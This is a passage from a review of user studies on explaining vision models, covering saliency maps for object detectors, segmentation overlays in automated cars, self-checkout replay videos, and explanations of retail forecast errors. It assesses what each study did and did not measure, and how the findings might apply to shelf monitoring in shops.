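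The study tested whether people recognise the concepts, but not whether they can predict the classifier's output or catch its errors. It also had no group that saw plain photographs sorted by the classifier's certainty, so it is still unknown whether a modern concept display would work better than the printed sheet.

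## Studies in which people see detection or segmentation output

A sheet of sorted photographs shows staff what a model decided but doesn't explain why. In one experiment, people learned about an object detector in a similar way, and half of them also saw saliency maps. Object detection is closer to shelf monitoring than classification is, because a detector marks places in a picture, but the pictures in this experiment showed traffic.

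### Learning from marked mistakes

For *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (2024), Qi, Zhang and colleagues recruited 68 people aged 18 to 30 from a university. They used YOLOv5s, a detector that draws boxes around vehicles, and photographs of unusual road scenes in which it missed vehicles about as often as it raised false alarms by boxing something else.

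Participants took two tests both before and after training, with different photographs each time. In the forward simulation test, they saw a photograph with a box around every real vehicle. They clicked on the vehicles they thought the detector would find, and on anything else they thought it would mistake for a vehicle. In the counterfactual simulation test, they saw a vehicle that the detector had found, then the same vehicle partly covered by a small block of coloured noise, and predicted whether the detector's output would change.

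In training, all participants looked at 32 photographs with the detector's hits boxed in green, its misses in blue and its false alarms in red. Half could also switch to a saliency map of each photograph. The table shows how results changed after training and whether the maps made a difference.

| Measure | After training | Effect of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of false alarms predicted | higher (p < 0.001) | none found (p = 0.845) |
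| Telling hits from misses | no clear change (p = 0.244) | none found (p = 0.533) |
| Judging the effect of covering part of a vehicle | better (p = 0.009) | none found (p = 0.713) |

Qi and colleagues had expected the maps to help. They calculated beforehand that 34 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so a large benefit is unlikely, but they could have missed a small one.

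It is less certain that people learned from the marked results. Every participant saw them, so some of the improvement may come from taking the tests a second time. Participants also made more guesses in total about where false alarms would occur after training. Someone who clicks on twice as many lamp posts and shop signs will catch more of the detector's false alarms, even without a better idea of which objects cause them.

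The researchers used a stricter measure for hits and misses, which extra clicking cannot improve:

d′ = z(share of hits that the person expected the detector to find) − z(share of misses that the person expected it to find),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A person who expects the detector to find 80 percent of its hits and 60 percent of its misses scores 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. A person who expects it to find 80 percent of both scores 0. This was the measure that did not improve in either group.

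Training also did not improve participants' estimates of how well the detector performed overall. At first they expected it to find vehicles about as well as they had themselves. After training they dropped this assumption, but their new estimates were no closer to the truth. Qi and colleagues call this an illusory sense of understanding, but the study does not show misplaced confidence because they did not ask participants how well they thought they understood the detector.

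The part of this experiment that takes less work is the more promising one for a store. A supervisor could mark the hits, misses and false alarms on 32 shelf photographs in an afternoon, and new staff could study them in a few minutes. To find the misses, the supervisor would have to include photographs that triggered no alert and compare them with the shelves.

### Looking where the detector looks

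Qi and colleagues think the maps added nothing because people were already looking at the areas that mattered to the detector. Eye tracking showed that participants with maps looked at much the same places during training as those without.

The researchers then combined the participants' gaze on each photograph into a heatmap and ran a deletion test on it, as if it were a saliency map. By this test, the gaze maps were about as faithful to the detector as the real saliency maps (p = 0.960 for the difference in forward simulation). The two kinds of map also tended to score well on the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.79.

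*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with this study, found that human gaze maps were generally even more faithful to detectors than the usual gradient-based maps. Making saliency maps more similar to human gaze made them more faithful for detectors but less faithful for classifiers. This may be why maps helped people with some classifiers. A classifier can identify an animal from the snow around it, where people might not think to look, while a detector has to locate the vehicle.

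The gaze evidence shows that people and the detector both depended on the vehicles, but not that they used the same features of them. In the simulation tests, boxes marked the vehicles and probably drew people's eyes to them. Deleting a vehicle from a photograph will naturally lower a detector's confidence that it is there.

If a shelf monitor finds lemonade bottles by their shape and labels, staff will probably look at those features anyway and learn little from a heatmap. The result for vehicles does not rule out a heatmap being useful when the monitor depends on the price rail.

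People seem able to get some information from detectors' saliency maps. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), 32 online workers compared maps from a more accurate and a less accurate detector for 242 objects that both had found. They preferred the more accurate detector's map in 50.2 percent of the comparisons and the other in 27.4 percent. But the workers only judged which explanation was better and did not predict what either detector would do next. A retailer choosing between two systems would learn more by counting their errors on its own shelves.

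### Objects that leave no trace on the map

The method behind the maps in Qi's experiment helps to explain why they were no use for misses. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a program makes a separate heatmap for each object that the detector found, then adds them up:

heatmap = Σ μ(hₘ).

Here hₘ is the heatmap for the m-th detected object, and μ rescales it to run from 0 to 1. An object that the detector missed has no term in the sum, so its area on the map stays cold unless a neighbouring object's heatmap overlaps it.

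Because of the rescaling, viewers also can't tell from the colours which detection had the stronger support. Suppose a detector finds two bottles, and the highest values in their heatmaps are 6 and 2. After rescaling, both are 1, so the two bottles look equally warm.

Nobody has tested such maps with groceries, but the same arithmetic would apply. If a detector overlooks a misplaced carton of milk among the lemonade, the carton will look as cold on the map as the bare wall beside the shelf. An employee cannot tell from the map whether the detector responded weakly to the carton or not at all. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out a similar problem with classifiers, whose saliency maps may highlight evidence for a class but do not show that evidence is absent.

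Segmentation offers a way around this that detection does not, because a segmentation model labels every pixel. If it misses the lemonade gap, it must have labelled those pixels as something else, perhaps "bottle". A screen that tints only the gaps will show nothing there, but one that tints every class would show the colour for bottles over an empty space, and an employee could spot that without a heatmap. Tinting every class also makes the picture much busier, which passengers in automated cars have complained about.

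### Passengers and the segmentation overlay

In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) at Ulm University in Germany studied how people respond to an overlay of what an automated car detects. In the first of two online studies, 32 people watched five videos of the same simulated ride. One video had no overlay. The other four showed coloured masks, either on a tablet in the car or directly over the view through the windscreen, and the masks covered either road users alone or both road users and signposts.

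Average trust was highest with the full windscreen overlay (5.17), compared with 4.59 and 4.65 for the two tablet versions and 4.29 for no overlay. The difference between the full overlay and no overlay was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The tablet versions also took more mental effort than the windscreen versions, probably because people had to match two pictures, as an employee does when holding a tablet in front of a shelf.

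All the masks in the simulation were perfect, so the second study used real footage of a drive through Ulm. A segmentation model coloured it in, with errors and flickering. Each of 41 people watched the video with and without the overlay. These are the averages:

| Rating | Without overlay | With overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 16.61 | 21.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mental effort | 8.05 | 8.85 |

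The only significant difference was in situation awareness, which normally means knowing what is going on around you. The questionnaire recorded how well people felt they knew this, and nobody checked whether they had noticed more pedestrians.

Participants also rated the car's ability to recognise things more highly when they saw the overlay, despite its visible errors. However, one participant trusted the system less with the overlay and commented, "The visualization made me realize, how bad the recognition still works". Colley and colleagues suggest that the flickering helps people see what the car can and cannot recognise, but they did not ask participants to predict where the model would fail. Without such a test, we cannot tell whether the higher ratings or the disappointed participant's view was more accurate.

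The simulation study did include one question about the car with a correct answer: how far away it detected objects (35 metres). People guessed about 30 metres for road users and 35 for signposts, and the kind of display made no significant difference to their guesses.

### Detection, prediction and planning

A self-driving car detects objects, predicts what other road users will do and plans its own path. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) compared displays of all three in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*. They randomly assigned 216 people in the United States to eight groups, one for each combination of displays, including no display. Detection appeared as a segmentation overlay, prediction as symbols above pedestrians and arrows in front of other cars, and planning as arrows along the car's own path.

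None of the displays changed how understandable people found the car. The segmentation overlay raised ratings of how well people understood the traffic situation, but only when the planned path was also visible. Showing the path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5.

The predictions had the clearest effects, mostly bad. They raised mental effort from 9.89 to 12.40 on a 20-point scale and lowered ratings of how well the car recognised pedestrians from 5.65 to 4.51 out of 7. People also thought the car steered worse, although every group watched the same drive.

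People who saw no display rated the car about as highly as any other group did, although they knew nothing about how it worked, and ratings often fell when a display revealed errors. Colley and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overtrust, because it suggests that people expected too much of the car before they saw its errors.

This is plausible, but Colley and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the ratings. People found the predictions cluttered and complex, and may have blamed the car for an annoying display. The researchers drew the arrows by hand, so only the masks and pedestrian symbols came from real models. To demonstrate overtrust, they would have needed to compare people's expectations with the car's actual performance.

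That comparison would have been difficult, because the models processed the video only after the drive. An overlay that missed a cyclist could not have affected the car's behaviour. In a shop, the mask and the alert come from the same model, so an employee who sees a bad mask has good reason to doubt the alert.

### The same overlay for several days

Store staff would see an overlay every day, and first impressions may not last. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people each watched six eight-minute videos of rides, one every morning and evening for three days. The videos showed real traffic with a segmentation overlay and symbols for what pedestrians were about to do.

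Between the first and third day, average trust rose from 3.43 to 3.92 out of 5. Rated predictability rose from 3.83 to 4.05 out of 5, and perceived safety from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. Mental effort and self-rated situation awareness did not change significantly.

Every participant saw the overlay, so it may not have caused the increase in trust. They also sat through 48 minutes of driving without an accident, which might have reassured them just as much with nothing on the screen. The model did not improve over the three days, so the extra trust could mean that people had learned what the car could do or had got used to its mistakes.

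Half of the participants wrote comments, and many described errors, such as the model labelling a statue as a person and missing people at a bus stop. Some found the colours and flickering distracting, and one reported headaches. Participants ranked the vehicle masks as the best part of the display. Much of the criticism was about the pedestrian symbols, which changed rapidly and were often wrong. This suggests that if a store's overlay is reliable for gaps but not for misplaced products, it might be better to show only the gaps.

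A later study by some of the same researchers casts doubt on the idea that familiarity alone builds trust. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), 74 people took simulated rides on three days. After the first day, some kept the same display, while for others a program went on adjusting what it showed, and the size and transparency of the parts, according to their ratings. (A further group had no display at all, but the analysis over three days compares only the groups with one.)

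Across all participants, trust did not change significantly from day to day. With a fixed display, perceived safety stayed almost the same, and people found the display less useful and less attractive over time. With continued adjustment, trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 and perceived safety from 1.4 to 2.2. The rides were shorter and less frequent than in Jansen's study, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

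The adjustment program is a questionable model for shops because it searched for the display that people rated best, without rewarding displays for exposing the car's mistakes. It could also make masks fainter or remove them. A vendor could use the same method to make staff trust a poor shelf-monitoring system. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only opinions, and that the adjustments could affect how well people monitor the car.

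A study of spoken explanations showed the conflict between comfort and honesty more clearly. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, put 39 people in a driving simulator where the car announced what it was doing and why. Some announcements were vague and hid the car's perception errors, while others named what it had detected, correctly or not. People felt less safe and more anxious when specific announcements revealed many errors than when they revealed few. Their anxiety may have been appropriate, since a car that often misidentifies what is in front of it deserves less trust. But a system that reveals its errors would score worse on questionnaires about comfort.

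### Seeing the scene through the masks

Segmentation can also help people see a scene, whatever they think of the model. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* (Cohen, Borowsky and Lanir, 2025) reports two user studies of how well people perceive hazards and follow the situation when a few flat colours replace much of the detail in a driving scene. Such video is smaller than the full video, so it could be sent faster to someone taking over an automated car from a distance.

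Colouring only selected types of object often worked as well as the realistic view, and sometimes better. Perhaps the colours drew attention to the important objects and left the rest of the street recognisable.

Colouring only the gaps in a shelf photograph follows the same principle, and might help an employee find them faster among several hundred products. This is an inference from street scenes, and it assumes that the model finds every gap. If it colours only four out of five, the fifth may be harder to notice than in a plain photograph, because the employee will look for the colour. A shop trial should therefore measure how many uncoloured gaps people find, as well as how quickly they find the coloured ones.

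### From the road to the shelf

Qi's study is the most relevant of these to a shop, because participants had to predict what the model would do. The Ulm studies relied almost entirely on ratings. In Jansen's study, a participant whose trust rating rose from 3 to 4 did nothing differently in the car. Participants had no output to accept or reject, so readers cannot calculate over-reliance or under-reliance from the results.

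Passengers also see a moving picture, so even those who know nothing about segmentation can tell that the model is uncertain when a mask flickers or jumps from one object to another. They couldn't see this in an alert with a single photograph. A store could instead take five photographs a few seconds apart and show staff whether the gap appears in all of them. A gap that appears in only some would be a good reason to check, though the model can also make the same mistake in all five.

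Vehicles and pedestrians are easy for anyone to recognise, so the participants could see many of the errors for themselves. Store staff could also see errors in how shelf gaps are marked, but would find it much harder to see when nearly identical bottles are mixed up.

Like the passengers, a shopper at a self-checkout hasn't chosen the system or learned how it works. Passengers in these studies could worry about an error but could do nothing about it. A shopper often can. For example, if the checkout system draws a box around the shopper's own phone and marks it as an unscanned item, the shopper can point to the box and show the attendant the phone.

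## What is known from shops

Shops use cameras to look for empty shelves and missed scans. Researchers have suggested ways to explain these systems to staff but have not yet tested segmentation explanations in a controlled trial.

*Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), which uses augmented reality to explain object detectors, is relevant but is not direct evidence about shops. In its first user study, participants looked for a detector's weaknesses among similar-looking objects, much as an employee might on a shelf. However, only six people took part, and five of them rated their knowledge of machine learning as advanced or expert.

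The best-documented case from real shops is the checkout replay, a short video of an item that the shopper apparently failed to scan.

### The checkout replay

Tesco introduced video replays at some British self-checkouts in May 2025. According to the BBC's *Tesco shoppers mock 'VAR'-style cameras at self-checkout*, overhead cameras identify when a shopper fails to scan an item properly. The screen then plays a video of the attempt with the message: "The last item wasn't scanned properly. Remove from bagging area and try again." Tesco did not say how many stores had the system.

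By July, Lidl had installed similar technology in two London stores, according to Retail Gazette's *Lidl follows Tesco in rolling out ‘checkout VAR’ to tackle shoplifting*. RetailDetail's *New in the fight against shoplifting* (2025) reports that the video plays before payment so that shoppers can correct the mistake. If they don't, staff have to step in, according to Retail Systems' *Lidl trials 'VAR-style' self-service checkouts to combat shoplifting*.

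The replay is evidence of what happened at the checkout, but it does not show why the system concluded that the item was unscanned or how often the system is wrong. This may hardly matter to the shopper, who handled the item a few seconds ago and can compare the video with what they remember. The replay therefore gives them a way to check the system's conclusion, as Fok and Weld recommend.

The check works well for someone who put a bottle straight into the bag without thinking, but someone who remembers moving the bottle across the scanner also needs to know whether the scanner registered it.

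In *Self-Checkout Loss*, Gamman, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) suggested showing a large icon for every scanned item so that shoppers and staff could match the icons with the goods. This is one of 20 design ideas they developed after observing shoppers and staff with the help of Asda, Carrefour, Lidl and Tesco. For a shopper who has six bottles but scanned only five, a row of five bottle icons beside the replay would be more informative than the replay alone.

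Public accounts of the technology are vague. The trade site Retail Insight Network says the camera tracks each product's movement. The Grocer describes a system at Home Bargains that analyses hand movements, and another, from the company Trigo, that compares what shoppers take from the shelves with what they scan. Engineers could build any of these with segmentation masks, bounding boxes or neither. No public documentation seems to show that Tesco's or Lidl's system uses segmentation, so the replay is evidence about showing people a camera's view, not about explaining a mask.

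### Jokes and complaints

Many shoppers found the replay funny. It reminded them of football's video assistant referee (VAR), who reviews recordings of disputed moments. One person wrote "VAR Decision – Tuna Disallowed" under an Instagram video that had more than 3.5 million views.

Others objected to the cameras. One shopper told the BBC that the technology punishes people who use the checkout honestly. Another wanted to know who can see the footage, whether the police get it and whether it includes children. A Reddit user quoted by The Grocer complained of being constantly treated like a thief.

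None of the shoppers in these two reports said that the video was hard to understand or had accused them wrongly. It may be easy to understand, but a few comments can't show how often people misread it. People who post about a checkout may also feel more strongly than most. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), which interviewed 22 American retail workers, dealt with a similar problem. It recruited some participants through a Reddit forum called "retailhell", then added 12 through a Facebook advertisement in case the others were unusually frustrated.

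The complaints were mostly about surveillance, and a heatmap would not have answered any of them.

### What it means when shoppers scan again

The industry group ECR Retail Loss commissioned a study of self-checkouts by Matt Hopkins of the University of Leicester, with data from 39 retailers. When the screen asked shoppers to check or rescan an item, they corrected the mistake in more than 80 percent of cases, according to a June 2026 report in the trade magazine Convenience Store.

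This figure measures what people did, so it is more useful than a rating of trust. But people can obey a prompt without understanding it. Some may scan the item again just to get out of the shop, and a thief may do so after noticing that the camera works. Retailers' estimates of the share of loss from unscanned items that is deliberate range from 6 to 80 percent, so it is hard to say how many corrections fixed honest mistakes.

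The figure also does not show over-reliance, meaning the share of wrong prompts that shoppers obey. Suppose a checkout shows 100 prompts, 90 right and 10 wrong, and shoppers scan the item again after 85 of them. Over-reliance is zero if all 85 prompts were right, but 100 percent if 75 were right and 10 were wrong. Shoppers who obey a wrong prompt may pay for the same item twice.

Wrong prompts could be common even with a good system. Missed scans occurred in 1 to 4.8 percent of the self-checkout transactions in Hopkins's study. Suppose a system catches all of these but also flags 2 percent of the other transactions. For every 1,000 transactions, it would give 10 right prompts and about 20 wrong ones at the lower rate of missed scans, and 48 right and about 19 wrong at the higher rate. The 2 percent figure is invented, and retailers do not seem to publish the real one.

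The University of Leicester also reports that technology for identifying missed scans reduced losses by 9 percent, and personal display monitors reduced them by 12 percent. According to The Grocer, these monitors show customers footage of themselves as they scan. They don't need a model to find mistakes, and they don't provide explanations. Part of the replay's effect may therefore come from reminding people that a camera is watching, whatever the video shows. The two percentages may come from different stores, so the difference between them means little. Retail Customer Experience reports that the study's recommendations include measuring self-checkout losses more rigorously.

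Companies report similar success with prompts. The American chain Kroger says that shoppers correct over 75 percent of self-checkout errors without an employee, according to Chain Store Age's *Kroger rolls out visual AI-based self-checkout*. Kroger's supplier, the Irish company Everseen, says in *Retail Shrink Statistics* that shoppers correct over 80 percent of missed scans themselves and that its system reduces staff interventions by 30 percent. Everseen has an obvious interest in reporting favorable numbers.

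The technology is still spreading. In August 2026, Everseen announced that it would install it in 200 stores of the British supermarket chain Morrisons after a successful trial. The announcement, *Everseen Adds UK Retailer to Improve Customer Experience at Self-Checkout* (Ohlemeier, 2026), mentions on-screen prompts that let shoppers correct missed items, but no replay.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of prompts with and without a replay. A supermarket could easily run one by showing the video with a random half of the prompts, then having someone review the recordings to see which prompts were right. This would show whether the replay helps people reject wrong prompts or only makes them more likely to follow any prompt.

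### One employee, ten checkouts

A Tesco employee told the BBC that they were grateful for the new system. They said they felt like a security guard as well as a shop worker, and often had to watch ten self-checkouts alone.

Self-checkout staff often seem to work alone and struggle to keep up. ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022) reports a survey, partly funded by Everseen, of more than 6,000 self-checkout staff at nine large retailers. It found that 59 percent usually worked alone and 38 percent were responsible for seven or more machines. Almost two thirds said they could cope with their machines only when it was quiet, or not at all. About a third said violence or verbal abuse occurred at least weekly.

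The survey's results suggest that staff would have little time for saliency maps that take practice to read, although it did not test explanations. One in three respondents had received only about an hour of training before starting on self-checkout. Staff also have to deal with age checks, security tags and weight alerts, often many times an hour.

A short video is easier to fit in. Retail TouchPoints' *How Computer Vision is Reducing Shrink and Reshaping Store Operations*, an article written by a vendor, describes systems that send employees a clip of the event that triggered the alert, and presents this as making them more likely to act. That would help only if the alert is right. Unlike the shopper, the employee may not have seen the event and so may have no memory to compare with the clip. If the clip makes a wrong alert more convincing, a stressed employee may confront an innocent customer.

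### Explaining bad sales forecasts

The most careful study of explanations with people from a retail company used tables instead of pictures. For *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2020), Lucic, Haned and de Rijke worked with Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer whose analysts forecast its stores' sales. The company was interested in more complex models, but its analysts struggled to accept them when a forecast was far off.

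The researchers trained a model on 45 features of each store, such as its floor area and advertising costs. They called an error large if it was greater than

Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁),

where a quarter of all errors are smaller than Q₁ and three quarters are smaller than Q₃. About 4 percent of the forecasts had large errors.

To explain such an error, a program first picks the five features that mattered most to the forecast, using LIME. It replaces their values with random ones from the usual range and runs the model again, thousands of times. It keeps the versions in which the error would not have been large, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each feature among them. The "reasonable range" runs from one standard deviation below the mean to one above. These are three of the five rows in one explanation:

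| Feature | Value for this store | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising costs | 18,160.67 | 8,290 to 15,322 |
| Number of employees | 226 | 95 to 153 |
| Floor area | 2,013.60 | 972 to 1,725 |

The reader can see that the store was unusually large and spent an unusual amount on advertising. Each row also shows whether forecast sales rise or fall as its feature increases.

The study had 75 participants from Ahold Delhaize and the University of Amsterdam. The 44 who saw explanations agreed more strongly than the 31 who saw none that they understood why the model makes large errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they trusted the model, would support using it or thought its forecasts mostly reasonable. The same pattern held among the Ahold Delhaize participants alone.

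Participants who received explanations also took a short test. On each of two forward simulation questions, 84.1 percent correctly predicted whether a forecast would have a large error. On a counterfactual question, 75 percent correctly said how to change the features to avoid the error.

These scores are hard to interpret because the group without explanations did not take the test. In a trial run, the questions had confused people who had no explanation, so Lucic and colleagues instead asked this group whether they had enough information to tell why an error had occurred. That question may itself have made people feel they understood less. The researchers also recruited the two groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random, although the groups' initial attitudes did not differ significantly.

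People could also pass the test by learning a simple rule, that values outside the range mean a large error. This rule would work poorly in practice. In the paper's data, all five features lay outside their ranges for 48 percent of the large errors, but also for 24 percent of the reasonable forecasts. Among 1,000 forecasts, that is about 19 of the 40 large errors and 230 of the 960 reasonable forecasts, so predicting a large error whenever all five were out of range would be right only about 8 percent of the time.

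The method is meant to explain errors once the real sales are known, not to warn of them in advance. But participants who felt they understood the errors may have overestimated what they could do with that understanding. The Ahold Delhaize participants included data scientists, human resources strategists and senior executives, who have more time to study a table than someone in the drinks aisle.

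### Explaining recommendations to shoppers

Zimmermann, Mora and colleagues, in *Enhancing brick-and-mortar store shopping experience with an augmented reality shopping assistant application*, tested explanations with potential shoppers. They designed a phone app that recognises a product through the camera and recommends others. In an online experiment, 252 people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland saw pictures of shelves without the app, with the app, and with a version that explained its recommendations. They rated each from 1 to 5:

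| Rating | No app | App | App with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.80 | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| Informativeness | 2.92 | 3.35 | 3.67 |
| Irritation | 2.23 | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Intention to buy | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| Trust in the app | – | 3.12 | 3.16 |

The explanations made the app seem significantly more useful and informative. They did not significantly change trust or the intention to buy.

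The explanations included nutritional tables, friends' comments and highlighted parts of the product. The highlighted parts are the closest to a saliency map, but the ratings don't show which kind of explanation people found useful. A nutritional table is informative whether or not it explains the recommendation. The study did not test whether people could predict what the app would recommend, and everyone used a mock-up at home instead of an app in a shop.

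### What retailers and shoppers say they want

In *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2025) gave retail decision-makers a questionnaire about a model that sets prices for home delivery slots. The decision-makers were willing to give up some of the model's performance for better explanations. They liked visual displays and counterfactual explanations, such as what would happen if the retailer added a delivery slot. The paper does not give the number of retail decision-makers who took part. Their interest in "what if" questions is encouraging for simple tests like covering the price rail with cardboard, but they were considering explanations of prices, not of camera images.

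Everseen surveyed 200 retail executives and more than 1,000 American shoppers in January 2025. According to RetailWire's *How Should Retailers Address AI Transparency?* (2025), 72 percent of the shoppers said that AI in shops needs more transparency, and only 31 percent felt they fully understood AI. Signs at the store entrance were the most popular way of telling people about it, chosen by 64 percent of shoppers, while 50 percent chose notifications at the self-checkout.

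These figures come from a vendor and concern whether a shop tells people that it uses AI. A shop can do this with a sign at the door, but the sign won't help anyone judge a particular alert. The 31 percent figure measures how well people feel they understand AI, with no test of whether they do.

### Proposals for explaining shop cameras

Daase, Haertel and Turowski, in *Explainable Business Intelligence for Video Analytics in Retail*, argue that people with limited technical knowledge should be able to verify the results of retail AI even if they cannot understand how it works. They suggest letting future users propose test cases for a system. Store staff could do this well. For example, an employee who knows that the lemonade sits far back on a tilted shelf could ask the supplier to include that shelf in the tests. The paper proposes this idea but does not test it with users.

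Tiribelli, Giovanola and colleagues (2024) made the proposal closest to explaining segmentation in a shop, in *Embedding AI ethics into the design and use of computer vision technology*. They examined VRAI, a system that counts shoppers using semantic segmentation, recognises them again from above and detects when they take products from a shelf. It had 24 cameras in one shop of about 1,500 square metres.

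A panel of ten people, drawn from focus groups that included ethicists, engineers, retailers and members of the public, rated how explainable VRAI was. On average, they gave it 2.0 out of 10 for the quality of its explanations and 3.7 for trust. These scores are opinions, and low ones are unsurprising for a system that Tiribelli and colleagues describe as a black box.

The paper proposes SPANet as a remedy, an object recognition method that combines prototypes with words. It might mark a shopper's fingers and a box, and add the label "taking product". Tiribelli and colleagues expect this to help staff understand what shoppers do, but they report no test with staff. The words could make a prototype easier to interpret than the unlabelled patches in earlier experiments. But an employee can already see a hand taking a box from a shelf, and the label would not show whether the model had relied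 on the hand or on something behind it.

They argue for SPANet mainly on privacy grounds. They write that post-hoc explanations are not feasible where a shop may not store images, because these explanations require stored data. This is true when someone wants to investigate an alert a day later, but it is less convincing for live alerts, because a program can compute a Seg-Grad-CAM heatmap while the image is still in memory and then delete both. An employee viewing a prototype display the next day would also need a stored picture of the event. The display needs stored training images too, though a shop could have its own staff pose for those.
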